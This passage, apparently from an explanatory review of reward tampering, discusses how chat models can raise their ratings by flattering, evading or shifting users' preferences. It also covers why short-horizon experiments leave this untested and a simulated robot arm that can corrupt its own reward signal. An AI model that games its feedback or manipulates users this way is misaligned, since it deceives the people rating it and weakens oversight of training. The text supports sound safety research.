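Collecting feedback in batches weakens the incentive to tamper with it, but the model can still influence it. If a reply changes a user's tastes and she rates next month's version more highly, that reply gets no credit in the training described here. Even where training uses only data collected beforehand, Kumar and colleagues expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which brings the influence back. People also select among versions of a model. If a chat model increased engagement by changing what its users want, this would count as a success in a week-long live test, even though no single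 reply earned reward for it.

Experiments with short horizons leave the longer paths mostly untested. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute the lack of an increase to unstable training, so the result doesn't show that longer horizons are safe.

A learner may also never discover that it can tamper. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a simulated robot arm that can corrupt its own reward signal in one region of space, with no human feedback involved. Random movements are very unlikely to lead to a tampering policy, and a standard learning algorithm typically discovers one only when the arm's target happens to lie inside that region. An algorithm that has found no hack may therefore not have had such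 a target yet.

The language models depended much less on luck to discover tampering. Their training also explored only by random sampling, but some ordinary replies were already a little more flattering or evasive than others, and higher ratings reinforced those replies. Kumar and colleagues had expected this difference, arguing that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when the task requires talking to the supervisor than when it involves only inanimate objects. A chatbot can affect its user's rating with every reply, whereas the arm has to reach a particular place to affect its reward.
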